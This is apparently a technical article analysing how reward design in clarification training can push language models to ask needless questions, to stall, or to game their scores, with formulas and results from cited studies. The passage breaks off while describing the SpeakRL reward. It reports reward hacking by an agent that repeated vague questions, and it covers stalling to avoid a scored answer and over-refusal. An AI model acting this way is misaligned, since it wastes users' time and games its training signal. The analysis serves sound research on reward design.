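# Clarifying questions as a hedge against being wrong in reward-trained models

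## Why a model might ask a question to avoid being wrong

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks before answering, to find out what the user wants or to get missing information. Chat models of 2023 and 2024 asked few of them. Researchers have since trained models to ask more, often by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a request, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In much of this work, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct. A model scored this way could learn to ask even when the request is clear, because asking a question loses fewer points than a likely mistake. This behaviour, called hedging by asking here, is a hypothesis about what training does, and several experiments found that models came to ask fewer questions instead.

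### One clear request, four possible replies

The request "How many islands are included in the federated states of Micronesia?" has one reading, but it is hard to answer because the model has to recall an exact figure (607, counting islets). Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, included it among 1,960 test questions for small models. A version of Llama 2 trained to answer immediately gave 600. Another version, trained to ask first, asked "Which specific islands are you referring to?" GPT-4, playing the user, replied that it meant all the islands and islets in the country. The final answer was then 607.

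As an inquiry into what the user meant, the question was useless, since the reply only restates the request. Yet a right answer followed where the direct one was wrong. Part of the explanation may lie in the set-up. GPT-4 could see the expected answer while it wrote the reply, and although Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that contained the answer outright as a failure, the mention of islets looks like a hint. The model that gave the final answer had also gone through different fine-tuning from the one that answered at once. Still, the effect goes beyond one picked example. On the 788 test questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 in its best always-asking version. (The measure is F1, which rewards overlap between predicted and expected answers, here on a scale to 100.)

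A model that is unsure of the number has four options:

| Reply | What reaches the user | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer ("600") | A figure at once, possibly wrong | A wrong figure misleads the user; in training the model loses L points |
| Ask ("Which islands?") | A question | The user spends time and effort replying; in training the model loses c points, and c may be zero |
| Abstain ("I don't know") | No figure, but a fair warning | The user has to look elsewhere; the model gives up the point for a correct answer |
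| Refuse ("I can't help with that") | No figure, and a hint that the request was improper | The user has to look elsewhere with less idea why; the model's loss depends on how the training scores refusals |

The training reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts L points for an error and c points for each question. Refusing is meant for unsafe requests, so refusing this safe one would be an over-refusal.

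A wrong answer hurts the user and lowers the model's score. A clarifying question always takes some of the user's time or effort, but it lowers the score only if the reward includes a penalty for asking.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) similarly weighed the effort each kind of reply demands of the user against its usefulness. They also list "interrogating" the user with more than three questions, and "hedging", which in their paper means giving a long answer that covers many cases rather than asking a question.

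### How clarification training works

The trainers need requests whose full meaning they know and the model does not. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, make them out of ordinary question-and-answer datasets. One original describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his ECG. The shortened version mentions only a patient with chest pain and an ECG. The conversation then runs like this:

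1. The model reads the shortened request and writes a reply.
2. A second language model, the judge, decides whether the reply is a question or a final answer.
3. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals the details the model asked about, and the model gets another turn.
4. If it is a final answer, the judge compares it with the known correct one and scores it.

In step 3, a simulated user stands in for a real one. Reinforcement learning needs a great many trial conversations, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulation spares people from sitting through all of them. The paper's simulated user has a complete description of an image, answers only what the assistant asks, and may run out of patience. The paper adds impatience deliberately because a program, unlike a person, doesn't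 lose time by answering questions. Unless designers limit the simulated user's patience, cap the number of turns or deduct points, the assistant can ask questions in training without penalty.

An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues add points for individual questions along the way. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, stay closer to a pure outcome reward. In their shopping game, a customer refers to an item with a phrase that fits several, such as "that jacket". The model can ask about one attribute, such as brand or price, and a scripted user returns the true value, or it can name an item, which ends the game. The right item earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1. Each question subtracts 0.1, and the model may ask at most three. In the notation above, L = 1 and c = 0.1 (the paper writes λ for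 c).

With two candidate jackets left, a blind guess earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering correctly earns 0.9. With one left, answering immediately earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9. So the score favours a question exactly when the reply can change the answer. But the Micronesia problem can't come up in this shop, because a clear reference leaves only one candidate, so the model never gets a request that is clear but still hard to answer correctly.

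### How GRPO turns scores into behaviour

All three projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares several attempts at the same request.

Take the two jackets again, and sample four whole conversations, the number Khebour and Krishnaswamy use. Suppose the model guesses right in one (1 point), guesses wrong in another (−1), and in the remaining two asks one question and then answers correctly (0.9 each). The group's average is 0.45. GRPO subtracts that average from each score r and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.84 here. The result is the attempt's advantage:

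A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The lucky guess gets an advantage of +0.66, the wrong guess −1.73, and the two conversations with a question +0.54 each. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the conversations with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the wrong guess. The lucky guess has the highest advantage in this group. But over many groups, wrong guesses are as common as lucky ones and their advantages are larger in size, so the model shifts towards asking.

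*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with other attempts at the same prompt. In this version, the whole conversation gets the same advantage, so Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. The calculation also doesn't account for why a conversation scored well. If asking about "which islands" tends to precede a better answer, GRPO reinforces that question just as it would reinforce one that cleared up a real ambiguity.

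### Worth asking, hedging or stalling

The wording of a question rarely shows whether a model needs the information or is trying to avoid being wrong. The two kinds of question differ in how the reply affects the model's response, how much effort the question takes from the user, and whether the model goes on to give an answer.

For a question that is worth asking, Pranav M R and colleagues give a definition. Its value is the expected improvement in the user's outcome once the user has replied:

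V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's reply, y is what the assistant then produces, and U(y) is its worth to the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect if it hears the reply first, and the second is the best it can expect if it responds now. If somebody orders a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of has a high value if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but hardly any otherwise. A question is justified only if its value exceeds the trouble it causes. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) takes this condition from earlier work on clarification. Training can push a model toward questions that meet it. In a study by Pranav M R and colleagues with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more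 closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

A model starts to hedge by asking questions when its training reward penalises a question too lightly for the burden it puts on the user, or an error too heavily for the harm it does. Under the reward in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), asking scores higher than answering when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for the question. Suppose a question about a clear request would raise the expected score by 0.2, the reward deducts 0.1 for asking, and the user would rate the lost time at 0.3 on the same scale. The reward then favours asking, even though the user would rather not have been asked. Whether asking scores higher depends on the penalties for an error and for a question, and on the model's chances of being right before and after the user replies.

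A model can learn to ask empty questions even when its reward doesn't penalize errors. In preliminary runs for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal in response to vague questions, such as whether it had any additional information to provide. The agent soon did little but repeat them. The researchers call this reward hacking, and they switched to a stricter simulated user for training. Because the agent was rewarded for getting information rather than for avoiding errors, this behavior is related to hedging by asking but isn't direct evidence for it.

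Stalling means continuing to ask questions so that no final answer is ever scored. If a wrong answer scores −1 and an unfinished conversation scores 0, a model that is more likely wrong than right does best by never answering. Zhao and colleagues remove this incentive by giving a model −2.0 if it is still asking on the last turn, compared with −1.0 for a wrong answer. Their evaluation also requires an answer on the last allowed turn, "to avoid degenerate conversations". The limit of three questions in the jacket game has a similar effect. Neither rule prevents hedging, because a model that hedges does eventually answer, with a better chance of being right.

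Evaluators mostly measure over-asking, or asking when a request is clear or more than it needs. *LHAW* (2026), for example, flags repeated questions, questions about information already in the task, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement. Zhao and colleagues count the conversations in which a model keeps asking after it has every missing detail. These counts don't show why models over-ask. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game, the untrained model asked something in about half of the cases that needed no question, and most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, which the game's reward did not cause.

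### Why researchers began training models to ask

Treating a question as a decision under uncertainty is an older idea than language models. In 2000, Paek and Horvitz proposed using expected utility to choose between acting and asking. The recent training was prompted by a complaint that models guess. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues asked three leading chat models, "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about soccer, Gemini answered about American football, and none of them asked which sport the user meant. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classified more than 23% as severely under-specified; GPT-4 answered most of them directly too.

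Both groups suspected that the preference data used to train these models favors complete answers over clarifying questions. Annotators usually compare candidate replies for the next turn of a conversation, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. A complete answer that assumes one reading of the request looks more helpful to them than a question, whose benefit comes a turn later. Herlihy and colleagues add that annotators may misjudge what real users want.

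This account is plausible, but both papers offer it as conjecture. The nearest thing to a test is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two ways to rank candidate questions. One used an existing reward model built on single-turn preferences, and the other simulated the user's reply and checked whether the model then reached the expected answer. The second gave better final answers for all three base models (for Llama 2, an F1 of 32.8 against 28.3), so single-turn judgements seem to pick worse questions. The comparison doesn't show whether those judgements caused the habit of guessing, because every model in it always asked a question.

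Later clarification training builds on the remedy of judging a reply by what happens afterwards, but this can introduce the opposite error, in which the model asks questions about requests that are already clear. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a model asks on ambiguous requests than on clear ones. Zhang and colleagues preferred the direct answer when it did as well as a question. This removes questions that make no difference to the result, but not the Micronesia question, which did better than the direct answer.

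The Llama 2 model trained under this rule to choose between asking and answering agreed with the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same overall rate. It did better at recognising the clear requests that it would answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%). The gaps are modest, but they suggest that the model had learned more about when its own answer would be right than about when the request was unclear.

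## When a reward makes asking better than answering

A model that asks a question when it predicts its answer would be wrong, whether or not the request is unclear, may simply be doing what scores best. Whether asking scores best depends on four numbers: the penalty L for a wrong answer, the penalty c for asking a question, the chance p that the model is right if it answers now, and the chance q that it is right if it answers after the user replies. These numbers determine the expected reward of answering and of asking, meaning the average score of each over many requests with the same p and q.

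### Break-even points

A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L. A model that answers now is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = (1 + L)p − L

If it asks first and then answers, q takes the place of p and the question costs c:

(1 + L)q − L − c

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1 + L)(q − p) − c. Asking is therefore better than answering when

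q − p > c / (1 + L)

The factor 1 + L is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, because a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L. Asking a question increases the expected reward if the accuracy it adds, multiplied by 1 + L, is greater than the reward lost by asking.

Abstaining earns 0. Answering beats it when p > L/(1 + L), and asking beats it when q > (L + c)/(1 + L). With c = 0.1, the break-even points are:

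| Penalty L | Gain in accuracy needed for asking to beat answering | p needed for answering to beat abstaining | q needed for asking to beat abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Suppose a model gets a request right 95% of the time if it answers at once and 98% of the time after a reply, again with c = 0.1. At L = 1, answering earns 0.90 and asking earns 0.86, so the model should answer. At L = 4, answering earns 0.75 and asking earns 0.80, so it should ask. The question prevents three errors in a hundred either way, but each prevented error is worth 2 points at L = 1 and 5 points at L = 4. Before subtracting c, the question therefore adds 0.06 at L = 1 and 0.15 at L = 4. Asking becomes the better choice when L rises above about 2.33, the point where this gain equals c.

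Only the penalty differs between the two cases. At L = 4, the request is just as clear and the model has the same information. A designer who raises L to discourage confident mistakes therefore also makes asking questions more attractive, unless c rises too.

Models don't always take the action that the break-even points identify as highest-scoring. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six language models multiple-choice questions and told them the scoring, with 0 points for declining to answer. In one output, with a confidence of 0.95 and a penalty of 8, the model calculated an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and correctly concluded that it should answer. In another, with the same numbers, the model wrongly reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the gain, even though 0.95 is above the break-even point of 0.89. When a wrong answer lost a point and a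 right one earned nothing, declining was always best, yet the models declined only 6–42% of a set of hard science questions. They declined 93–99% of the time when the same payoffs were presented as a gamble with no question to answer. In reinforcement learning, the model usually isn't told the payoffs and has to learn the better action from its scores.

### Chow's rule, with a question added

The threshold for abstaining is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding when a pattern recogniser should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) states a version of this rule based on penalties. The classifier receives one penalty for a mistake and another for abstaining, and it should abstain when the expected penalty for its prediction is higher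 than the penalty for abstaining.

Measuring each outcome as a loss relative to a right answer gives the same threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 + L, and an abstention loses the 1 point that a right answer would have earned. The expected loss from answering is (1 − p)(1 + L), which exceeds the loss from abstaining exactly when p < L/(1 + L).

Unlike a rejection, a question lets the model apply Chow's rule again after the reply. This makes some questions worth more than the simple formula gives. Suppose L = 4, c = 0.1 and p = 0.6. Half of the possible replies would make the model certain, and the other half would leave it at 0.6, so q = 0.8. If the model has to answer after the reply, asking earns 5 × 0.8 − 4 − 0.1 = −0.1, slightly worse than abstaining at once. But if it answers only after the useful replies and abstains after the others, asking earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. So a reward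 of 0 for "I don't know" can make asking more valuable, even though it also gives the model an alternative to asking.

### Free questions

With c = 0, the condition for asking reduces to q > p, so any gain in accuracy is enough, whatever the value of L. Even a reward with no error penalty, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, favours asking whenever the reply might help.

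For an ideal reasoner, q is never below p. Whatever the user replies, the model can still give the answer it would have given without asking, and it should switch only if the reply makes another answer more probable. Its accuracy, averaged over the possible replies, therefore can't fall, and it rises if any of them would lead to a better answer. This is the standard result that free information never has negative expected value. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, calculated this value to choose questions for a spoken dialogue system.

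A right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining and every other cautious action except asking penalty-free questions. Wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), so the break-even point for abstaining is p = 0, and even a wild guess does at least as well as "I don't know".

The Llama 2 results on clear questions give a rough idea of the size of the incentive. If the reward is the F1 score divided by 100, always asking would earn a higher reward than answering directly as long as the penalty for asking was below about 0.13.

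Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real model can do worse after getting a reply to its question. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared answers with and without a clarifying exchange. GPT-3.5 wrote both the question and the reply and was given the possible readings, so the exchanges were about as helpful as the researchers could make them. On ambiguous English sentences for translation into French, GPT-3 preferred the intended translation 50.0% of the time without clarification and 85.8% with it. Two Llama 2 chat models fell from 50.0% to 43.2% and 40.9%, which Zhang and Choi attribute to weak translation ability. For such a model, q is less than p, so asking lowers the expected score even when the reward doesn't penalize questions.

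### The range in which asking is a hedge

The calculation so far takes c as given. In Paek and Horvitz's system, designers could get it from the users who would have to answer the questions, by eliciting their utilities through psychological experiments or direct assessment tools. In a reward for training a language model, the designer chooses c, and nothing ensures that it matches the burden a question places on the user.

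Suppose that the user's reply always resolves the uncertainty (q = 1), that L = 1, and that the training reward deducts 0.02 per question. Asking then has a higher expected reward than answering when 1 − p > 0.02/2, or p < 0.99. If the deduction that reflects the user's actual burden is 0.3 on the same scale, the user wants a question only when 1 − p > 0.3/2, or p < 0.85. When p is between 0.85 and 0.99, the reward favors asking although the user would prefer an answer. At p = 0.90, for example, answering is worth 0.80 both under the training reward and to the user, while asking is worth 0.98 under the training reward and 0.70 to the user.

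This is the range in which asking is a hedge. In general, write c and L for the numbers in the training reward, and c_u and L_u for what a question and an error really cost the user. The model hedges by asking when

c / (1 + L) < q − p < c_u / (1 + L_u)

Setting the penalty for questions too low widens the range, and so does overstating the harm of an error. If the designer correctly sets c at 0.3 but uses L = 4 when the user's true value is 1, the model should ask whenever p is below 0.94, but the user wants it to ask only below 0.85. To correct this without changing L, the designer would have to raise c to 0.75. If the left side of the inequality is larger than the right, the range is empty and the model makes the opposite mistake of answering some requests when the user would have preferred a question.

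The harm from an error also depends on what happens next. Paek and Horvitz point out that people appear to weigh the effort of clarifying now against the effort of working out a misunderstanding later. In a chat, a user who notices a wrong guess can often correct it in one message. If that correction always works and reduces the value to the user by d, guessing is worth 1 − (1 − p)d and asking is worth 1 − c_u, so asking is better only when (1 − p)d > c_u. With d = 0.4 and c_u = 0.3, that means p below 0.25. A training conversation that ends at the first answer leaves no room for correction, so it overstates the harm of a wrong guess that the user could easily have spotted, but not of one the user would have believed.

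### Unclear requests and missing knowledge

A model can be wrong because it misread the request or because it doesn't know the answer, and a clarifying question normally helps only with the misreading. Zhang and Choi make this distinction central, arguing that a system should ask when its prediction is wrong and clarification would improve it, rather than whenever it is likely to be wrong.

Their distinction fits into the formulas if p is split in two. Let r be the chance that the model has picked the intended reading, and k the chance that it answers correctly once it has the right reading. If a wrong reading always leads to a wrong answer, then p = rk. A good reply settles the reading, so q = k, and the question adds

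q − p = k(1 − r)

For a clear request, r = 1 and the question adds nothing. If asking carries any penalty, answering directly earns more reward, however large the penalty for errors. This narrows the hypothesis about hedging considerably. A reward can favour questions about clear requests only if the exchange improves the answer in some way other than settling the reading. The simulated user might give away a hint, as probably happened with the islands of Micronesia, or the extra turn might give the model a second chance to work the problem out.

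When a request is nearly clear, the reward can favor asking even though the user would prefer an answer. Zhang and Choi's example is "She's from Boston", which typically doesn't mean Boston, Georgia. Say the chance of some other Boston is 3% and the model would answer correctly once it knew the city. Asking then raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.03. If training deducts 0.02 for asking and L = 1, that exceeds the training threshold of 0.01 but is well below the user's threshold of 0.15. A model trained to the optimum of this reward would ask which Boston, and most users would find that tiresome.

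When a model knows little, questions are less valuable and abstaining can be the best choice. In Zhang and Choi's test on open-domain questions, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%. If every request had those average chances of a correct answer and c were 0.1, asking would earn 0.14 at L = 1, and answering would earn 0.04. At L = 4, asking would earn −1.01 and answering −1.41, so asking would still be better than answering, but abstaining would be best. Experiments that offer only answering and asking can't show that a model would prefer to abstain.

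### More than one question

When several questions are possible, the model chooses again after every reply. Researchers on spoken dialogue worked this out with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when the true state of the world is hidden. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review the approach. The hidden state includes what the user wants. Speech recognisers of the time got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, so even a clear request could reach the system garbled. The system keeps a probability for each thing the user might want, updates these probabilities after every utterance, and acts to maximise the expected sum of rewards. In the notation used here, and without the discount that such models usually apply to later rewards, the value of a set of beliefs b is

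V(b) = max { (1 + L)p(b) − L, 0, −c + E[V(b′)] }

The three terms stand for answering now, abstaining, and asking. The symbol b′ is the model's belief after the reply, and E averages over the possible replies.

Looking only one question ahead can give the wrong result. If a shop has four equally likely jackets, L = 4, c = 0.1, and each question halves the candidates, the model has an even chance of being right after one question. That is below the 0.80 it needs to answer, so stopping there earns −0.1, and abstaining without asking looks better. After two questions the model is certain and earns 0.8. Paek and Horvitz used the one-step calculation because an exact one has to consider every possible sequence of observations, and they cite earlier work that found the one-step version a reasonable approximation.

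The rewards in these systems had parts corresponding to L and c. In *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2001), Zhang, Cai and colleagues modelled a tour guide to the Forbidden City in Beijing that could answer visitors or ask which place or property they meant. It received a positive reward for an answer that matched the request, a negative one for a mismatch, and a penalty for every attempt at clarification. The reward also distinguished partly right answers from wholly wrong ones, which a single L can't do. Later systems typically had a simpler scheme, with a small penalty per turn and a large bonus for a successful conversation. If the bonus is 20 points and the penalty is 1, for example, dividing by 20 gives c = 0.05 and L = 0, so a question raises the expected reward if it adds more than five percentage points to the chance of success.

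Penalizing each turn changes how models rank. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* gives 1 point for identifying the user's intent and deducts points for the assistant's tokens and for ineffective questions. On success alone, K2-Think V2 would rank slightly above DeepSeek V4 Flash in its reasoning mode (74% against 73%). But it took about four turns per conversation to DeepSeek's one, and after deductions it scored −4.24 against 0.61.

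### Stalling

If a conversation reaches its turn limit on a question and the reward gives no score for the missing answer, a model that only asks free questions earns 0. That beats answering whenever (1 + L)p − L is negative, which means whenever

p < L / (1 + L)

This is the same threshold as for abstaining, and it doesn't depend on q. Below this threshold, the model gains by asking even if the replies are worthless, because the gain comes from never answering. At L = 4, stalling beats answering when the model's chance of being right is below 0.80, while at L = 0 stalling never beats answering.

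Penalizing each question reduces the incentive to stall but may not remove it. If the model must ask n questions to end the conversation without answering, and each carries a penalty c, stalling has a higher expected reward than answering when p < (L − nc)/(1 + L), where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the penalty for a wrong one. With L = 4 and three questions at 0.1 each, the threshold only drops from 0.80 to 0.74. Deducting at least L for an unfinished conversation works better, because the expected reward for answering is never below −L.

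The incentive to stall also depends on how the reward treats "I don't know". If an honest "I don't know" earns 0, it does as well as stalling with questions that carry no penalty and better than stalling with questions that do. If the scorer marks every reply without the correct answer as an error, "I don't know" earns −L, and stalling becomes the only way to avoid the penalty.

Paek and Horvitz's system had a way to avoid asking questions endlessly. In one example, a user keeps rejecting the system's proposed action. At first, the best response is to ask the user to confirm a new guess. As the failures accumulate, the system assigns a higher probability to a breakdown in the conversation itself, and after the third turn, troubleshooting has a higher expected utility than asking for another confirmation. If troubleshooting also fails, the system apologises and stops.

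### What the formulas take for granted

The break-even points assume that the model's decision reflects the true p and q. Doshi (2007) noted in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* that POMDPs need many parameters that are difficult to specify. Language models similarly struggle to estimate what a reply would add. Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question, samples ten replies that a user might give, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the replies spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the request is ambiguous.

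Of several methods for picking out the predictions that clarification would improve, INTENT-SIM scored highest in four of six combinations of model and task. But the best score in each combination was only between 0.53 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the most favourable case, asking about the 30% of requests that the method ranked highest achieved 49% of the gain from asking about all of them, compared with 30% for a random choice. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, and newer ones may well do better.

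A model that underestimates p can ask too often even when the reward exactly matches how much the user minds questions and wrong answers. With L = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 0.98, a model should ask when p is below 0.93. A model that is right 97% of the time but behaves as if it were right 90% of the time will ask, for an expected reward of 0.86 instead of the 0.94 it would get by answering. This looks like hedging from the outside, but it is caused by the model's underconfidence and not by the reward, so raising c would be the wrong fix.

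The formulas also assume helpful replies. *One More Turn, Less Regret* tested two models with simulated users who were cooperative, vague or contradictory:

| Model and user | Correct intent | Turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, cooperative | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, vague | 67.1% | 1.98 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, contradictory | 67.1% | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, cooperative | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.56 |
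| Llama 4 Maverick, vague | 77.4% | 2.03 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, contradictory | 76.9% | 2.47 | 0.49 |

Unhelpful users hardly changed q for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model needed more turns for each success. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, q got worse and the model also needed more turns.

The case for asking also assumes that users accurately report what they want. A user may misstate it, and a model that takes the reply at face value can end up less accurate than if it had never asked. Simulated users in training tend to be more reliable than real ones, because they know the intended reading and report it faithfully. Suppose p = 0.90, L = 1 and c = 0.1, so that a question has to add 0.05 to the model's accuracy. With a simulated user whose reply always resolves the ambiguity, it adds 0.10 and the model should ask. If real users' replies raise accuracy only to 0.93, the question adds just 0.03,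 and the model has learned to ask when it should answer, even though the designer set the penalties for errors and questions correctly.

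## What clarification training pays for a question

The break-even points assume that asking a question lowers the model's score by c or leaves it unchanged. Several published training methods instead add points for a question, which makes c negative. A model can then score higher by asking even when the reply can't improve its answer. How this affects the model's handling of clear requests depends on the rest of the set-up, especially on whether training includes any clear requests.

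### Losing points for any early answer

Zhao and colleagues score every turn of a conversation. For each shortened request they keep a list of the details they took out, and the judge checks which of these a question covers. The scores are:

| Turn | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers, rightly or wrongly | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
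| Before the last | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

On the last turn this is an ordinary reward with L = 1. On earlier turns even a right answer earns −2.0, so p drops out of the comparison. Take a conversation with room for one question and then a final answer, and add up the scores. If the question earns s points, asking earns

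s + 2q − 1

A question about none of the missing details (s = −0.8), followed by an answer that is certain to be wrong (q = 0), totals −1.8, which is still higher than −2.0. There is no break-even point here, because even a model that is completely sure of its answer scores higher if it asks something first.

The training was meant to stop models from guessing, and it did. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and its accuracy on AskMind, the part of their benchmark with missing details, rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model also asked fewer questions than the reward would allow. Taken literally, the −2.0 applies to every turn before the last, so a model that has learned everything from its first question should keep asking until the final turn. The trained model asked a superfluous question in only 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3% before training. A version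 trained to imitate example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, did so in 11.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested on IN3, a set of tasks for software agents, some vague and some clear. The untrained model responded directly to all the clear tasks. The trained model asked a question first on 37.5% of them, and a second version, trained on requests that contain false claims, did so on 50%. The test was probably tiny. Every published rate for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth and every rate for vague tasks is a multiple of one seventeenth, which would fit 8 clear tasks and 17 vague ones. With 8 clear tasks, the two trained models would have asked questions on three and four of them. Zhao and colleagues call this a more conservative bias, which trainers can tune to suit how much interaction is practical.

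On MedQA, a set of complete multiple-choice medical questions, the first trained model scored 93.6% with a single turn. The scorer marks a reply as wrong unless it ends in one of the options, so the model can have asked a question instead of answering in at most 6.4% of cases. The scores are a little hard to believe, since the second version got 99.2% and the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.3%. But if they are roughly right, the habit of asking didn't spread to every kind of clear request.

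In the requests with false claims, Zhao and colleagues kept all the original information and added confident mistakes. In their example, a user says that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why low blood sugar is nonetheless uncommon. The assistant corrects the mistake and then asks whether the user really meant metformin. The user confirms it, and the assistant gives an explanation it could have given straight away. The model trained on such requests asked at least one superfluous question in 46.3% of test conversations of this type, up from 0.8% before training. Its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on requests with missing details.

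A stricter version of the test requires the first message to contain only a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases, and its accuracy on the false-claim requests dropped from 84.0% to 1.0%. Zhao and colleagues intend this as a stress test and say it doesn't model normal conversation. Training a model to improve that score would teach it to withhold correct answers.

### A bonus for asking and then being right

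Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, pay for questions only when the final answer is correct. They want to turn reasoning models into "proactive inquirers", which pause in the middle of their reasoning to ask the user something. Their reward can be written as

R = S · 1(correct) · [1 + 1(ask) · E · H]

Here S is the base score for a right answer, and H is a judge's rating, between 0 and 1, of how helpful the questions were. E measures efficiency and equals (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of questions and N is the maximum number of turns, which was 5 in the experiments. One question leaves E at 1, and a second lowers it to 0.75.

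Everything turns on 1(ask), which Chen and colleagues don't define. Suppose it equals 1 whenever the model has asked something. A right answer is then worth S without a question and S(1 + EH) with one, so asking has the higher expected reward when

q > p / (1 + EH)

The judge's average rating on the mathematics test was 0.44. With one question at that rating, the threshold is 0.69p, so a model with a 95% chance of being right on a clear request would gain by asking unless the exchange lowered its accuracy below 66%.

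Now suppose that 1(ask) marks requests that need a question. Clear requests then earn no bonus, but a first question still carries no penalty, so the model should ask about them whenever q > p. This is a much weaker incentive to ask.

Chen and colleagues write that the reward favours direct answers to clear requests, which fits the second reading better. But the formula for E supports the first. With no questions, E would be 1.25, more than the maximum for a conversation with a question. So the formula seems to be meant only for conversations in which the model asked, and 1(ask) is probably there to remove the bonus from the others. A label for clear requests would have had little effect anyway, since the simulated user opens the training conversations with deliberately ambiguous requests.

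The document editing results also seem to fit the first reading. The trained model averaged 1.00 turns of clarification, which earns the full efficiency score. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text, was 41.36. A self-play version that worked without the simulated user scored 41.05, so the user's replies added almost nothing to the BLEU score. The replies clearly helped in mathematics and programming. Math accuracy was 32.7% with the simulated user and 20.8% without, and 22.9% of programs passed their tests with the simulated user, compared with 10.9% without.

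The bonus does more than encourage questions. When Chen and colleagues removed it and rewarded only correct answers, the mathematics model needed slightly more turns (2.04 instead of 1.80) and its accuracy fell to 27.5%. The efficiency term may have shortened conversations by making second and later questions less valuable.

For clear requests, Chen and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts that annotators labelled as ambiguous or not:

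| Model | Asks on ambiguous questions | Asks on unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Trained model | 49.5% | 29.5% |

The trained model separates the two groups by 20 percentage points, more than either of the others. It also asks for clarification on nearly three in ten questions that don't need it. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model identifies ambiguity rather than gaming its reward. The table doesn't show whether they are right, because it has no row for the same model before training. In their human study, eight members of the research group preferred the trained model to a reasoning model in 52.5% of blind comparisons, and the reasoning model in 19.6%. This doesn't settle the question either, because all the problems had a missing premise.

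### Scoring the question and ignoring the answer

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, leave the success of the task out of the reward altogether. Their model writes its reasoning between one pair of markers and its question to the user between another pair. The reward is

R = R_format + R_clarify

The format score is 1 if both pairs appear in the right order, and the model can get partial credit for only one of them. The second score comes from a judge, which is Claude Sonnet 4 in the main set-up. The judge is told to give 1 for a good question and 0 for a poor question or no question.

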